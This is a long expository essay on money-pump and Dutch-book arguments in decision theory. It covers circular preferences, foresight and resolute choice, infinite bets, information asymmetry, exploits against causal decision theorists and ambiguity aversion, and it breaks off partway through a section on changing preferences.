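# Money pumps against agents whose preferences change over time or who hold private information

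## What a money pump is and what it assumes

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept for free. The exploiter is whoever offers the trades and profits from them. Philosophers and economists use money pumps mainly to test preferences. If a pattern of preferences lets an exploiter take an agent's money for nothing, that is a reason to think something is wrong with the pattern. A Dutch book is a similar arrangement, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Economists often call money pumps Dutch books as well.

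The textbook victim of a money pump has circular preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A at the same time.

### Three trades around a circle

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the original example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. can have one of three university posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full professor to associate because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to him than the rank. His department head notices this and charges him $25 to have the associate post instead of the assistant one, then another $25 to become a full professor. The head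 then offers to switch him back to assistant professor for a further payment.

Davidson and his co-authors were making a point more about choice than about money. They argued that Mr. S. has no rational choice because, whichever post he picks, he likes another better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that they even meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free. He traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

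The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who owns a computer of type C and has $100. He prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case by more than a dollar. He pays $1 to swap C for B, $1 to swap B for A, and $1 to swap A for C. Now he has the computer he started with and $97. The exploiter can repeat the cycle, and after 33 rounds Alex would have $1 left.

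An agent with a fixed utility function cannot have preferences like these. Such an agent has one unchanging numerical ranking of final outcomes, dates included, and maximises its expected value: for each option it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. A circle would require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

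and no number is greater than itself. Suppose an owner values the three computers at 10, 8 and 5, and each dollar at 1. It will gladly pay a dollar to move from C to B and another to move from B to A. Then it will refuse to pay for C, having spent two dollars on an improvement worth five. Whether some cleverer arrangement of offers could still drain it is a separate matter.

One assumption behind the argument against circular preferences is that the agent will pay something for what it prefers. If Alex preferred B to C but would not pay a cent to swap C for B, the exploiter would earn nothing. Gustafsson answers that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they would still prefer it if getting it meant giving up some amount, perhaps a very small one. What the agent gives up need not be money. An agent that does not care about money does nothing irrational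 by giving it away, so an exploiter would have to take something the agent does care about.

A money pump also requires the agent's preferences to stay fixed during the trading. If Alex stopped preferring C to A after his second purchase, the pump would stop too. Several philosophers have objected that agents are free to revise their preferences in this way. Gustafsson replies that an agent that must give up its cyclic preferences to keep its money has conceded the point, since the argument was against those preferences. That seems right for an agent that changes its preferences to escape the pump, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences change during the trading for some other reason, perhaps to the exploiter's advantage.

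### What foresight changes

Alex treats every offer as if it were the only one he would get, which decision theorists call myopic. Suppose instead that he knows all three offers in advance and knows that the exploiter will leave as soon as he refuses one. He can then use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, then each earlier choice based on the later ones.

If Alex held A and $98, he would pay a dollar to swap A for C, because he prefers C to A. So when he holds B and $99, he can foresee that swapping B for A would leave him with C and $97. He prefers B to C, so he would keep B. At the start, then, he is choosing between C with $100 and B with $99. He buys B and refuses any further swaps. As in an ordinary purchase, he has spent a dollar to get a computer he prefers to the one he brought. *Risk*, a textbook chapter on expected utility, reaches the same result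 with a charge of one penny per swap.

Decision theorists classify agents by how they treat their own later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home to Ithaca, but who will want to stay on their island forever once he hears them. A naive agent wrongly expects its future preferences to match its present ones. A naive Ulysses sails up to the island untied, intending to carry on, and never gets home. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its future choices and plans around them, so a sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. He suffers some humiliation but reaches Ithaca. A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan even when its later preferences favour departing from it. A resolute Ulysses would listen untied and sail on despite wanting to stay.

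That last version of Ulysses is far-fetched. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, defenders of resolute choice mostly have other cases in mind, where the agent's preferences don't change and the problem is that they violate an axiom of expected utility theory.

Being naive does not protect an agent from the simple pump. A naive agent that owns A might plan to swap A for C, then C for B, and stop there because B is an acceptable final holding. But once it has B, it is offered A for a small fee, and because it prefers A to B, it pays to get A back.

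### A pump that works on an agent with foresight

Sophistication protected Alex from only one order of offers. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) found another order that exploits even a sophisticated agent. The agent again prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would still prefer A to B if A cost a dollar more. It starts with A and $100. The exploiter announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the trading.

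| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 and keep A | A and $99 | It hears the offer of B |
| Swap A for B, free | B and $100 | It hears the offer of C |
| Swap A for C, free | C and $100 | A and $100 |

Reasoning backward from the last offer shows why the agent accepts the opening one, a seemingly absurd invitation to give a dollar away. If offered C for A, the agent would accept, because it prefers C. Refusing the earlier offer of B would therefore leave it with C, and since it prefers B to C, it would take B. So refusing to pay the dollar would leave it with B and $100, and it prefers A and $99. It therefore pays a dollar to keep what it already had, knowing from the beginning exactly what the exploiter was going to do.

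Gustafsson accepts the objection that paying was rational given the agent's preferences. The agent could not have ended up with A and its full $100, because it could not count on itself to refuse the later swaps. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circularity is the only thing that prevents that outcome.

An earlier scheme by Rabinowicz, from 2000, already worked on agents that reason backwards. The exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all, and an agent using backward induction makes all three trades. Critics objected that this reasoning requires the agent to predict what it would do at points it could reach only by having already made a mistake, and to assume that it would choose rationally there. An agent that has just made a mistake may have little reason to trust itself not to make another.

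The 2020 pump avoids this because the recommended choice always ends the dealing. Such problems are called BI-terminating. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can then argue by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay the dollar. The agent would then reach the offer of B without having made a mistake, so it would still be rational and still trust itself. Suppose it were also rational to refuse B. The agent would then expect to take C next, and since it prefers B to C, refusing B would be a mistake. So it would take B. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore amounts to choosing B over A and $99, even though the agent prefers A and $99, so refusing cannot have been rational.

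The loss can be large. Suppose the agent always accepts one extra cent of cost to get the option it prefers, however much it is already paying. The exploiter first offers to let it keep A for $1,000,000.02. If it refuses, it can have B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. If it refuses every offer, it keeps A for free. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It prefers C for one cent to A for free, B for two cents to C for one, A for three cents to B for two, and so on up to the first offer, so it accepts that offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep A.

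Not every avoidable loss counts as a money pump. John Cantwell devised an arrangement in which an agent with circular preferences always pays for one of three goods when it could have had that good for free. The exploiter cannot tell in advance which good that will be. An agent that arrived with A might leave with B and a dollar less, in which case it has not paid for something it already had. Gustafsson does not accept this as exploitation, partly because the exploiter may have to give up something of its own to get the dollar.

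Resolute agents can escape even the 2020 pump. Such an agent decides at the outset to refuse all three offers, and it refuses C when offered, even though it would rather have C. It leaves with A and all its money. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend this as fully rational, arguing that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that serves it best overall, even if a particular choice does not. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, that person intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes one day of painful illness. By the afternoon the person has either been paid or not, so drinking gains nothing. Gauthier and McClennen accept the odd consequence that a person who did well to plan on drinking should still drink.

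Gustafsson thinks resoluteness loses its appeal once someone spells out how it works. When the agent is offered C, it prefers C all things considered, and its only reason to refuse is a decision it made earlier. If making the plan changes the agent's preferences so that it no longer wants C, then it avoids the pump by giving up its circular preferences. His argument is strong when preferences are circular, but less obviously so when the agent's earlier and later preferences are each orderly and merely disagree, because the plan then expresses something the agent once wanted for good reasons.

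### The equal-information condition

Both the 2020 paper and the later book require that the exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't. Under this equal-information condition, a loss counts against an agent's preferences only if the exploiter had no information advantage. A bookmaker who has already seen the result of a race can sell losing tickets even to people whose preferences are rational, because they don't know the result.

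This condition rules out the original pump as it is usually told. Alex loses his three dollars because each offer surprises him, while the exploiter has planned the whole series. In a fair test, the agent knows all the offers, their order, and what will follow each answer. Gustafsson mentions a variant, due to Briggs, that requires the exploiter to behave as the agent expects. Under that variant, the exploiter could have private information as long as it never used it to surprise the agent.

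The condition only bars the exploiter from knowing more than the agent. An exploiter who cannot tell what the agent wants knows less than the agent and so meets the condition, though exploitation is harder. But if an exploiter foresees a change in preferences that the agent does not, then on a strict reading the exploiter is better informed, and the agent's loss may reflect a bad forecast instead of bad preferences. The losses of a naive agent, which does not foresee such changes, therefore prove less about its preferences than the losses of a sophisticated agent, which does.

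The condition is also a rule about what a loss proves. The bookmaker keeps the money either way.

### Changed preferences, new information and a taste for variety

In the strict sense, an agent's preferences change when its ranking of the same fully described outcomes changes for a reason other than new information. Much behaviour that looks like preference change does not meet this definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well switch brands. She still wants healthy teeth and has only changed her mind about how to get them.

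Suppose a person likes pizza at lunch and tacos at dinner. At noon he would trade tacos for pizza, and at seven he would trade pizza for tacos. At breakfast, noon and seven, he prefers a day with pizza at lunch and tacos at dinner to a day with the meals reversed. One fixed utility function can represent all these choices because it ranks outcomes by both what he eats and when he eats it. Someone who recorded his swaps without the times would think he preferred each food to the other.

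Such tastes can be expensive, and the expense can look like a money pump. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. This person pays to travel in a circle every week and ends up where they started. Whether this is a money pump depends on whether they would prefer the result of refusing every trip. Refusing would have left them with more money and a whole week in Berkeley, which they like less, so the fares bought something they value and the trips are not a money pump.

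Davidson and colleagues used dates in the same way, to answer critics who said that preferences could reasonably be circular over time. Suppose a person prefers x to y and y to z today, and z to x tomorrow. If today's x and tomorrow's x are different outcomes, the person ranks today's x first, then y, then z, then tomorrow's x, and the preferences are not circular. But if outcomes could be distinguished as finely as one liked, no behaviour would count as circular, since one could always say that the second x was slightly different from the first. To limit this, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Pizza at noon and pizza at seven count as different, because hunger and habit give people ordinary reasons to care about the time.

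A real change of preference also requires the date of the outcome to stay fixed. On Monday, a man prefers pizza to tacos for Friday's dinner. On Wednesday, he prefers tacos for that same dinner, though he has learned nothing new about the food, the restaurants or his own appetite. No single ranking of dated meals fits his preferences on both days. This is a preference reversal over time, in which someone prefers one thing to another at one date and the reverse at a later date. A familiar cause is present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate. It can lead someone to prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50, but then take the single apple when day 50 comes.

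Some authors doubt that this kind of deep change ever happens and hold that only beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several kinds of evidence against this view. Feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones, many habits shift with age, and most adults can remember loving things as children that they no longer care for. A sceptic could redescribe some of this as learning, or as a fixed taste for different things at different ages, but would have to redescribe a great deal. Self-restraint is particularly hard to explain if a person's wants cannot change.

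The distinction matters for Mr. S. Davidson and colleagues wrote that they would reconsider their verdict on him if they learned that he had changed his mind about the full and the assistant professorship after his first two choices. In that case his preferences were never cyclic at any one time, and his ranking on any given day was not irrational. Yet if he then paid a third $25 to return to the assistant professorship, he would have paid the department head $75 to end up where he started.

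So an agent can still lose money when the charge of irrationality does not apply. The textbook case also leaves three questions open. Can an exploiter pump an agent that has a fixed utility function? Can it pump one whose preferences change, and if so, how fast? What difference does it make if the agent keeps its preferences secret?

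## When an agent with a fixed utility function can be pumped

An agent with a fixed utility function cannot have circular preferences, so nobody can drain it the way the exploiter drained Alex. In fact, under certain conditions, no series of trades of any kind can leave such an agent with less than it could have kept for free. The proof is short, and its conditions matter most because agents that fail one of them can lose money.

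### Why the agent is normally safe

Suppose the agent starts with item A and m dollars and accepts n trades. Let u₀ be the utility of what it holds at the start, and u₁, u₂ and so on the utility of what it holds after each trade. It accepts a trade only if it prefers what it gets to what it gives up, fee included, so

u₀ < u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ.

Suppose the trades have brought the agent back to A with c dollars less. Then u(A, m − c) is greater than u(A, m). But the agent likes money, so u(A, m − c) is also smaller than u(A, m). These cannot both be true, so the agent must have refused at least one of the trades. The argument works for any items in any order.

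The argument extends to gambles if the agent values each holding by its expected utility, given what it knows at the time. Only trades and news can change that value. A trade the agent accepts raises it. News can raise or lower it, but leaves it unchanged on average. For example, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads is worth $50 before the toss and either $100 or $0 afterwards, which averages $50. So at the outset, the expected utility of the agent's final holding is at least as high as that of its starting holding, which rules out a sure loss. The agent can still lose by chance, as it would if it bought the ticket for $40 and the coin landed tails.

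Some agents accept a trade only because they expect a better one to follow. For these agents, the proof compares plans. If the number of offers is finite, the agent can find its best plan by backward induction, and it will carry that plan out because its later choices use the same utility function as its earlier ones. The best plan is at least as good as refusing every offer, since refusing every offer is always one of the available plans.

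Such an agent does need to know what offers are coming. Suppose the owner who values computers A, B and C at 10, 8 and 5 holds B and pays a dollar to swap it for C, because the seller has promised to exchange C for A afterwards. If the seller then disappears, the owner has gone from 8 to 4, counting the dollar paid.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many trades, that the agent foresees the offers, and that the exploiter knows nothing the agent doesn't. It also assumes that the agent averages over outcomes with one consistent set of probabilities, and that its utility depends only on what it ends up with.

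### Infinitely many trades

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe several people who accept infinitely many good deals and end up worse off. One of them pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for a series of offers. At 12:00 the bank gives him roubles numbered 1 to 10, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. At 12:30 it gives him the next ten on the same condition, at 12:45 ten more, and so on, with infinitely many offers before 1:00. Each offer leaves him nine roubles richer. At 1:00 he has none, because he burned number 1 at 12:00, number 2 at 12:30, and every other rouble at some later time before 1:00.

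The chain of inequalities holds at every step in this example. But there is no last trade, so there is no final utility uₙ to compare with the starting utility.

In their best-known example, Satan's apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster. She can eat any finite number without penalty, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden. Whatever she does about the other slices, she is better off eating any given slice. She reasons this way about every slice, eats them all and loses Eden. This can happen even if the slices have a finite total value. For example, they could be worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

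*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* gives the general form of such cases, in which the utilities of successive choices approach one value while the utility of making all the choices is far lower. Agents in this position can be money-pumped even though their preferences have "no obvious defect of rationality".

Eve could save herself by committing at the start to stop after a thousand slices. She needs this commitment even though her preferences never change, unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because his were going to. Arntzenius and colleagues defended standard decision theory by arguing that a decision rule is not defective just because it leads to disaster for agents that cannot bind themselves, if it does so only for them. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replied that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory,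 and suggested rejecting it.

Gustafsson rebuts an argument based on a different infinite series of trades. The exploiter pays the agent a little more with every trade, and the agent can keep the money by refusing the next one. If it accepts every trade, it must return all the money and pay a penalty. If rationality required the agent to accept every trade, an agent with foresight would see at the first offer that accepting leads to the penalty, so it would refuse. Rationality therefore cannot require the agent to accept them all.

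Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the agent take nothing, since any particular stopping point would be arbitrary. The agent then passes up free money, but nobody has exploited it. Gustafsson admits that if passing up a sure benefit were a sign of irrationality, money-pump arguments would imply that perfectly good preferences are irrational.

His proof relies on refusal ending the trading, but Eve can refuse a slice and still be offered more. Foresight doesn't protect her, because if she expects to eat all the later slices, she will lose Eden anyway and might as well eat this one too.

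### Stakes without a ceiling

Vann McGee found a different failure in 1999, this time with bets. Someone offers the agent an infinite list of bets on a fair coin, which will be tossed until it lands tails. These are the first four, in Arntzenius and colleagues' version.

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent gains | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
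| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Every bet is favourable, because the gain is half as likely as the loss but more than twice as large. (The loss on bet 1 has probability zero.) But an agent that takes them all loses a dollar for certain. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, the agent gains $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4.

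An agent that took only the first four bets would gain about $1.94 on average. It would lose $1 if tails came within three tosses, win $45 if tails first came on the fourth, and almost certainly break even otherwise. Each further bet makes the prize larger but less likely, and the average gain stays just under $2. When the list has no end, no final bet offers the prize, so only the $1 loss remains.

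This works even if no single outcome has infinite utility. *Trust in Bayes* presents McGee's argument as one against any unbounded utility function. If utility were bounded, the list of bets would have to end. For example, if no prize could be worth more than 1,000 units, the exploiter could not offer the ninth bet, which needs a prize worth 1,533.

Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, explains the failure in terms of averages. In McGee's original version, each bet gains £1 on average, so the first n bets gain £n on average, yet the complete set loses £1. The statistician David Freedman proved that if the running total of wins and losses always stays within some fixed limit, even infinitely many favourable bets cannot add up to a sure loss.

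Freedman's theorem requires the agent's probabilities to be countably additive, which means that if infinitely many possibilities exclude one another, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Arntzenius and colleagues describe what can happen when this condition fails. The Archangel Gabriel believes that God will pick one of infinitely many planets, all equally likely, so he gives each an infinitesimal chance. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. Gabriel pays $2 if God picks that planet. If not, he receives 50 cents for the first planet, 25 for the second, and so on. He thinks each bet is favourable, but he is certain to lose $2 on one of them and win less than $1 in total on the others.

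The theorem doesn't apply to Eve, because it assumes that the result is the sum of the separate bets, and her expulsion can't be attributed to any one slice.

No real exploiter can make infinitely many offers, so these cases pose no practical danger to an agent. They matter more for theory. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases.

### A seller who knows more

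An agent much more commonly loses money because the other party knows more than it does. Suppose a bookmaker who already knows the result of a race charges $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain horse won. A buyer that thinks the horse had a one-half chance of winning expects to gain $10, but the bookmaker sells only losing tickets, so the buyer loses $40 every time.

The buyer mistakenly averaged over all tickets instead of only those the bookmaker was willing to sell. The bookmaker's willingness to sell a ticket is evidence about its value. Suppose the bookmaker has only a tip, which is right four times out of five, and sells when the tip is that the ticket will lose. The tickets on offer then win one time in five and are worth $20 each. A buyer that understands this will pay up to $20, which is also what the bookmaker thinks they are worth, so the tip earns the bookmaker nothing.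 The buyer will still end up with many losing tickets, but it won't lose money on average, because it buys only when the tickets sold on those terms are worth at least their price.

Milgrom and Stokey proved a general result of this kind in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Their traders begin with the same probabilities and have already made every exchange that would benefit them all. Each then learns something privately, and a new trade is proposed. If everyone is willing to make the trade, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, then every trader must be indifferent between making it and not making it. Private information alone doesn't let them gain from trading with each other, because anyone's eagerness to trade is evidence to the others that the trade may be bad for them.

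The theorem doesn't cover sellers who have some other reason to trade, such as needing cash. It also doesn't protect a buyer who thinks the bookmaker is guessing. But it does mean that the equal-information condition is stricter than necessary, because an agent that knows less than the exploiter is still safe as long as it knows how the exploiter's offers depend on the facts. An agent that works this out slowly will lose money in the meantime. If instead a seller doesn't know how much the buyer would pay, the buyer may keep a gain called an information rent.

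### Buying boxes from a good predictor

An agent following causal decision theory chooses the option whose effects are best on average, and treats everything its choice cannot affect as already settled. Under the main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent also counts its choice as evidence about the world. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor offers a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

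Causal decision theorists tend to end up with less money, but nobody has taken any from them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer in which they do pay a seller. The seller has two boxes, priced at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

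Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ that she predicted neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Together these come to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes has a chance of one half or better. Causal decision theory therefore values that box at

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more,

and tells him to buy. But whichever box he buys, the seller has probably foreseen it, and the chance that it contains money is only 25%. His average result is

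¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Evidential decision theory tells him to buy nothing, which costs nothing.

A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he cannot commit in advance not to. On Monday he evaluates that purchase as an outsider would and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Like the victim of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, he pays at the start because he cannot rely on his later choices.

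Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller need not know more than the buyer, because an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to the seller, who never has to look inside.

The buyer's utility function stays fixed throughout, and he wants dollars. The proof that a fixed utility function protects an agent from being pumped fails here because he assigns different probabilities to the same box at different times. When he is deciding whether to buy, he gives it at least an even chance of containing money. On Monday, and again as soon as he has paid, he gives it one chance in four. The proof assumes that an agent values a holding the same just after a trade as when deciding to accept the trade.

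The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, though defenders of causal decision theory could deny that anyone can predict them well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least five cents, but loses five and a half cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the possibility that the box offer could never arise, but leaves the question open.

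Tossing a coin would help. If the seller cannot predict how it lands, the buyer finds the $3 half the time and makes $0.50 on average. But under causal decision theory, tossing the coin is never strictly the best option, so a buyer can follow the theory and never toss one. The seller can also empty both boxes whenever she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it then causes a loss, so a buyer who follows the theory would not do it.

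Other defenders might say that causal decision theory is often inconsistent over time and that this is harmless. Before Newcomb's predictor observes them, causal decision theorists would pay to commit themselves to taking one box, and afterwards they take two. But in that case they lose their influence over what is in the box between the two decisions. Here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before both decisions, so nothing about the boxes changes between Monday and Tuesday.

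One change to the theory would tell the buyer on Tuesday to follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. That would stop him paying the $0.20, but he would still buy a box whenever there was no Monday offer. Another change would tell him to consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by whichever set is worst for it. He would then buy nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

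Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion in a closely related case with a safe third option. A cautious buyer might turn down an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1, but a more accurate seller could offer a bigger prize. If she were right 99% of the time, she could put almost $100 in each box and still profit.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz disputes that causal decision theory recommends buying a box. On the version he prefers, a choice must still look best at the moment the agent makes it. Buying either box fails this test, because deciding on one makes the other look better. Buying nothing fails too, so the rational course is to remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable.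 In that case Schwarz is inclined to think that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that there is no verdict on what is rational. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less useful for a computer program, which must act on Tuesday even if the theory gives no verdict.

Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a debt of $100 in the one before.

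Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to swap, A probably contains the debt and B nothing, so swapping costs $60 and keeping A costs $100. If it expects to keep A, then A is probably empty and B contains $100, so swapping would gain $40. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the swap either way. If the predictor is infallible, the agent loses exactly $60, whereas an evidential decision theorist would keep the box and break even. Schwarz's reply defends the swap but doesn't remove the loss. Schwarz argues that the predictor has given the two agents different boxes, and that paying $60 is sensible for the causal decision theorist because that agent's box really does contain a debt.

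### Disliking unknown odds

An agent can also have stable tastes for outcomes but not average over them in the standard way. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. One ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red. Someone averse to ambiguity prefers the heads ticket to the red ticket, and also prefers a tails ticket to a black ticket.

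No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Red would have to be less likely than heads, and black less likely than tails, but the probabilities of red and black must add up to 1, as must those of heads and tails. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore does not have a fixed utility function in the full sense, although its ranking of outcomes never changes.

Daniel Ellsberg, who made such examples famous in 1961, denied that this behaviour amounts to "throwing away utility". *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) argues that it does.

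Suppose the agent would give up $5 to have the heads ticket instead of the red one. It holds a heads ticket that carries a $1 fee. The exploiter offers to stop trading now if the agent accepts a second $1 fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will announce whether the coin and the ball match (heads with red, or tails with black), then offer to swap the heads ticket and its fee for a red ticket with no fee.

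If the announcement is "match", the two tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so the agent swaps to save the dollar. If it is "no match", the red ticket pays exactly when the coin lands tails. The coin is fair and the agent has no reason to favour heads, so it values the tickets equally and swaps in this case too. The agent can foresee this, so it knows that refusing the second fee will leave it with the red ticket. It currently prefers the heads ticket by $5, so it accepts the second fee, paying $2 in total to keep heads. It could have kept the heads ticket for only the first fee by refusing both the second fee and the swap.

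The argument doesn't depend on the coin being fair. If the agent would lean towards heads after hearing "no match", the exploiter starts with a tails ticket and offers a black one. When the coin and the ball don't match, the black ticket pays exactly when the coin lands heads, so the agent again finds it at least as good as its own ticket. One of the two versions works whichever way the agent leans.

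The proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay complete and transitive as it learns, that its tastes for outcomes stay fixed, and that it plans ahead. It also assumes that once the agent has ruled out a possibility, it ignores what its tickets would have paid in that case. An agent could avoid the pump by still taking those payoffs into account, but this is an odd way to choose between tickets. As in the 2020 pump, accepting the first offer ends the trading, which avoids the usual objection to backward induction.

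Earlier work found similar losses under stronger assumptions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in 2009 that naive ambiguity-averse agents can make choices that leave them worse off whatever happens, but held that sophisticated agents avoid these losses. In Elga and Gustafsson's pump, the agent pays because it is sophisticated. Elga and Gustafsson also exploit naive agents and agents that treat each offer as the last, using a different arrangement of offers.

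They concede that their result alone doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is irrational. Showing that would also require a proof that suitable agents without it are safe, and answers to the general objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. The protective result gives that proof for agents that average with one set of probabilities and face finitely many offers.

### Whether every agent has a fixed utility function

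In one sense every agent, however foolish, has a fixed utility function, and in that sense the protective result loses much of its interest. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) considers a traveller who, like the Berkeley commuter, pays $50 for each leg of a trip around a circle of three cities. If outcomes are entire histories of the world, this traveller may rank histories that include the round trip above those that don't.

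Any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent makes the choices it actually made and 0 to every other history. Under such a function, even Alex, who paid $3 to end up with his own computer, got what he most preferred.

Limiting the outcomes to the state of the world at a single moment doesn't solve the problem, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller is older, has new memories and may be sunburned. Ruling out all preferences about history would also be unreasonable. The 2019 post gives the examples of an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and a musician who wants to play a whole piece and not just its last note. Someone who knew only the state of the world at one moment might not be able to tell whether either had succeeded.

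If any utility function over histories is allowed, the proof fails at the assumption that the agent prefers A with more money to A with less. "A with $100, having refused every offer" and "A with $97, having made three trades" are then different outcomes, and the agent can rank them either way. A planning agent with foresight will still never choose a history it ranks below refusing every offer, but this no longer rules out any behaviour.

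The result becomes informative again once there is some independent reason to think that the agent doesn't care about the route. One test is to offer the traveller $150 to stay at home, which a person who loves the trip will turn down. Another is to tie all the trades to one future date. Suppose Alex trades vouchers, each for a different computer to be delivered next Friday. If he cares only about which computer arrives and how much money he has left, then paying for a series of trades that returns him to his original voucher makes him worse off by his own standards. If he pays because he enjoys exchanging vouchers, he should also be willing to pay to exchange worthless ones.

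Gustafsson would rule out some preferences about history directly. An agent might try to avoid a pump by caring, for its own sake, about whether it has been pumped. But by the last trade, the agent can no longer keep the original item for free, and he thinks it is irrational to let a sunk cost like that affect the choice. He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what a rational agent may want, of a kind that purely formal decision theory doesn't impose. The restriction doesn't seem to count against the author or the musician, who have ordinary reasons to care about the past.

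Utility over histories would also erase the difference between fixed and changing preferences. Take the man who on Monday wants pizza for Friday's dinner and on Wednesday wants tacos instead. A single utility function could fit both choices if it valued holding a pizza voucher on Mondays and a taco voucher on Wednesdays. But if he cares only about his money and what he eats on Friday, his preference has changed. Monday's trades then increase his utility under one function and Wednesday's trades increase it under another, so the inequalities no longer form the chain that protected the agent.

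## How changing preferences produce a sure loss

An exploiter can pump money from a man who changes his mind about Friday's dinner with two simple trades. On Monday the man holds a voucher for tacos on Friday, but he would pay up to $5 to have pizza instead, so he accepts the exploiter's offer to swap it for a pizza voucher for $1. By Wednesday he would pay up to $5 to have tacos instead of pizza, so he pays the exploiter another $1 to swap back. On Friday he eats tacos, as he would have without trading, but he has $2 less.

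Write u for his ranking on Monday and v for his ranking on Wednesday. He made the two trades because

u(pizza, −$1) > u(tacos, $0) and v(tacos, −$2) > v(pizza, −$1).

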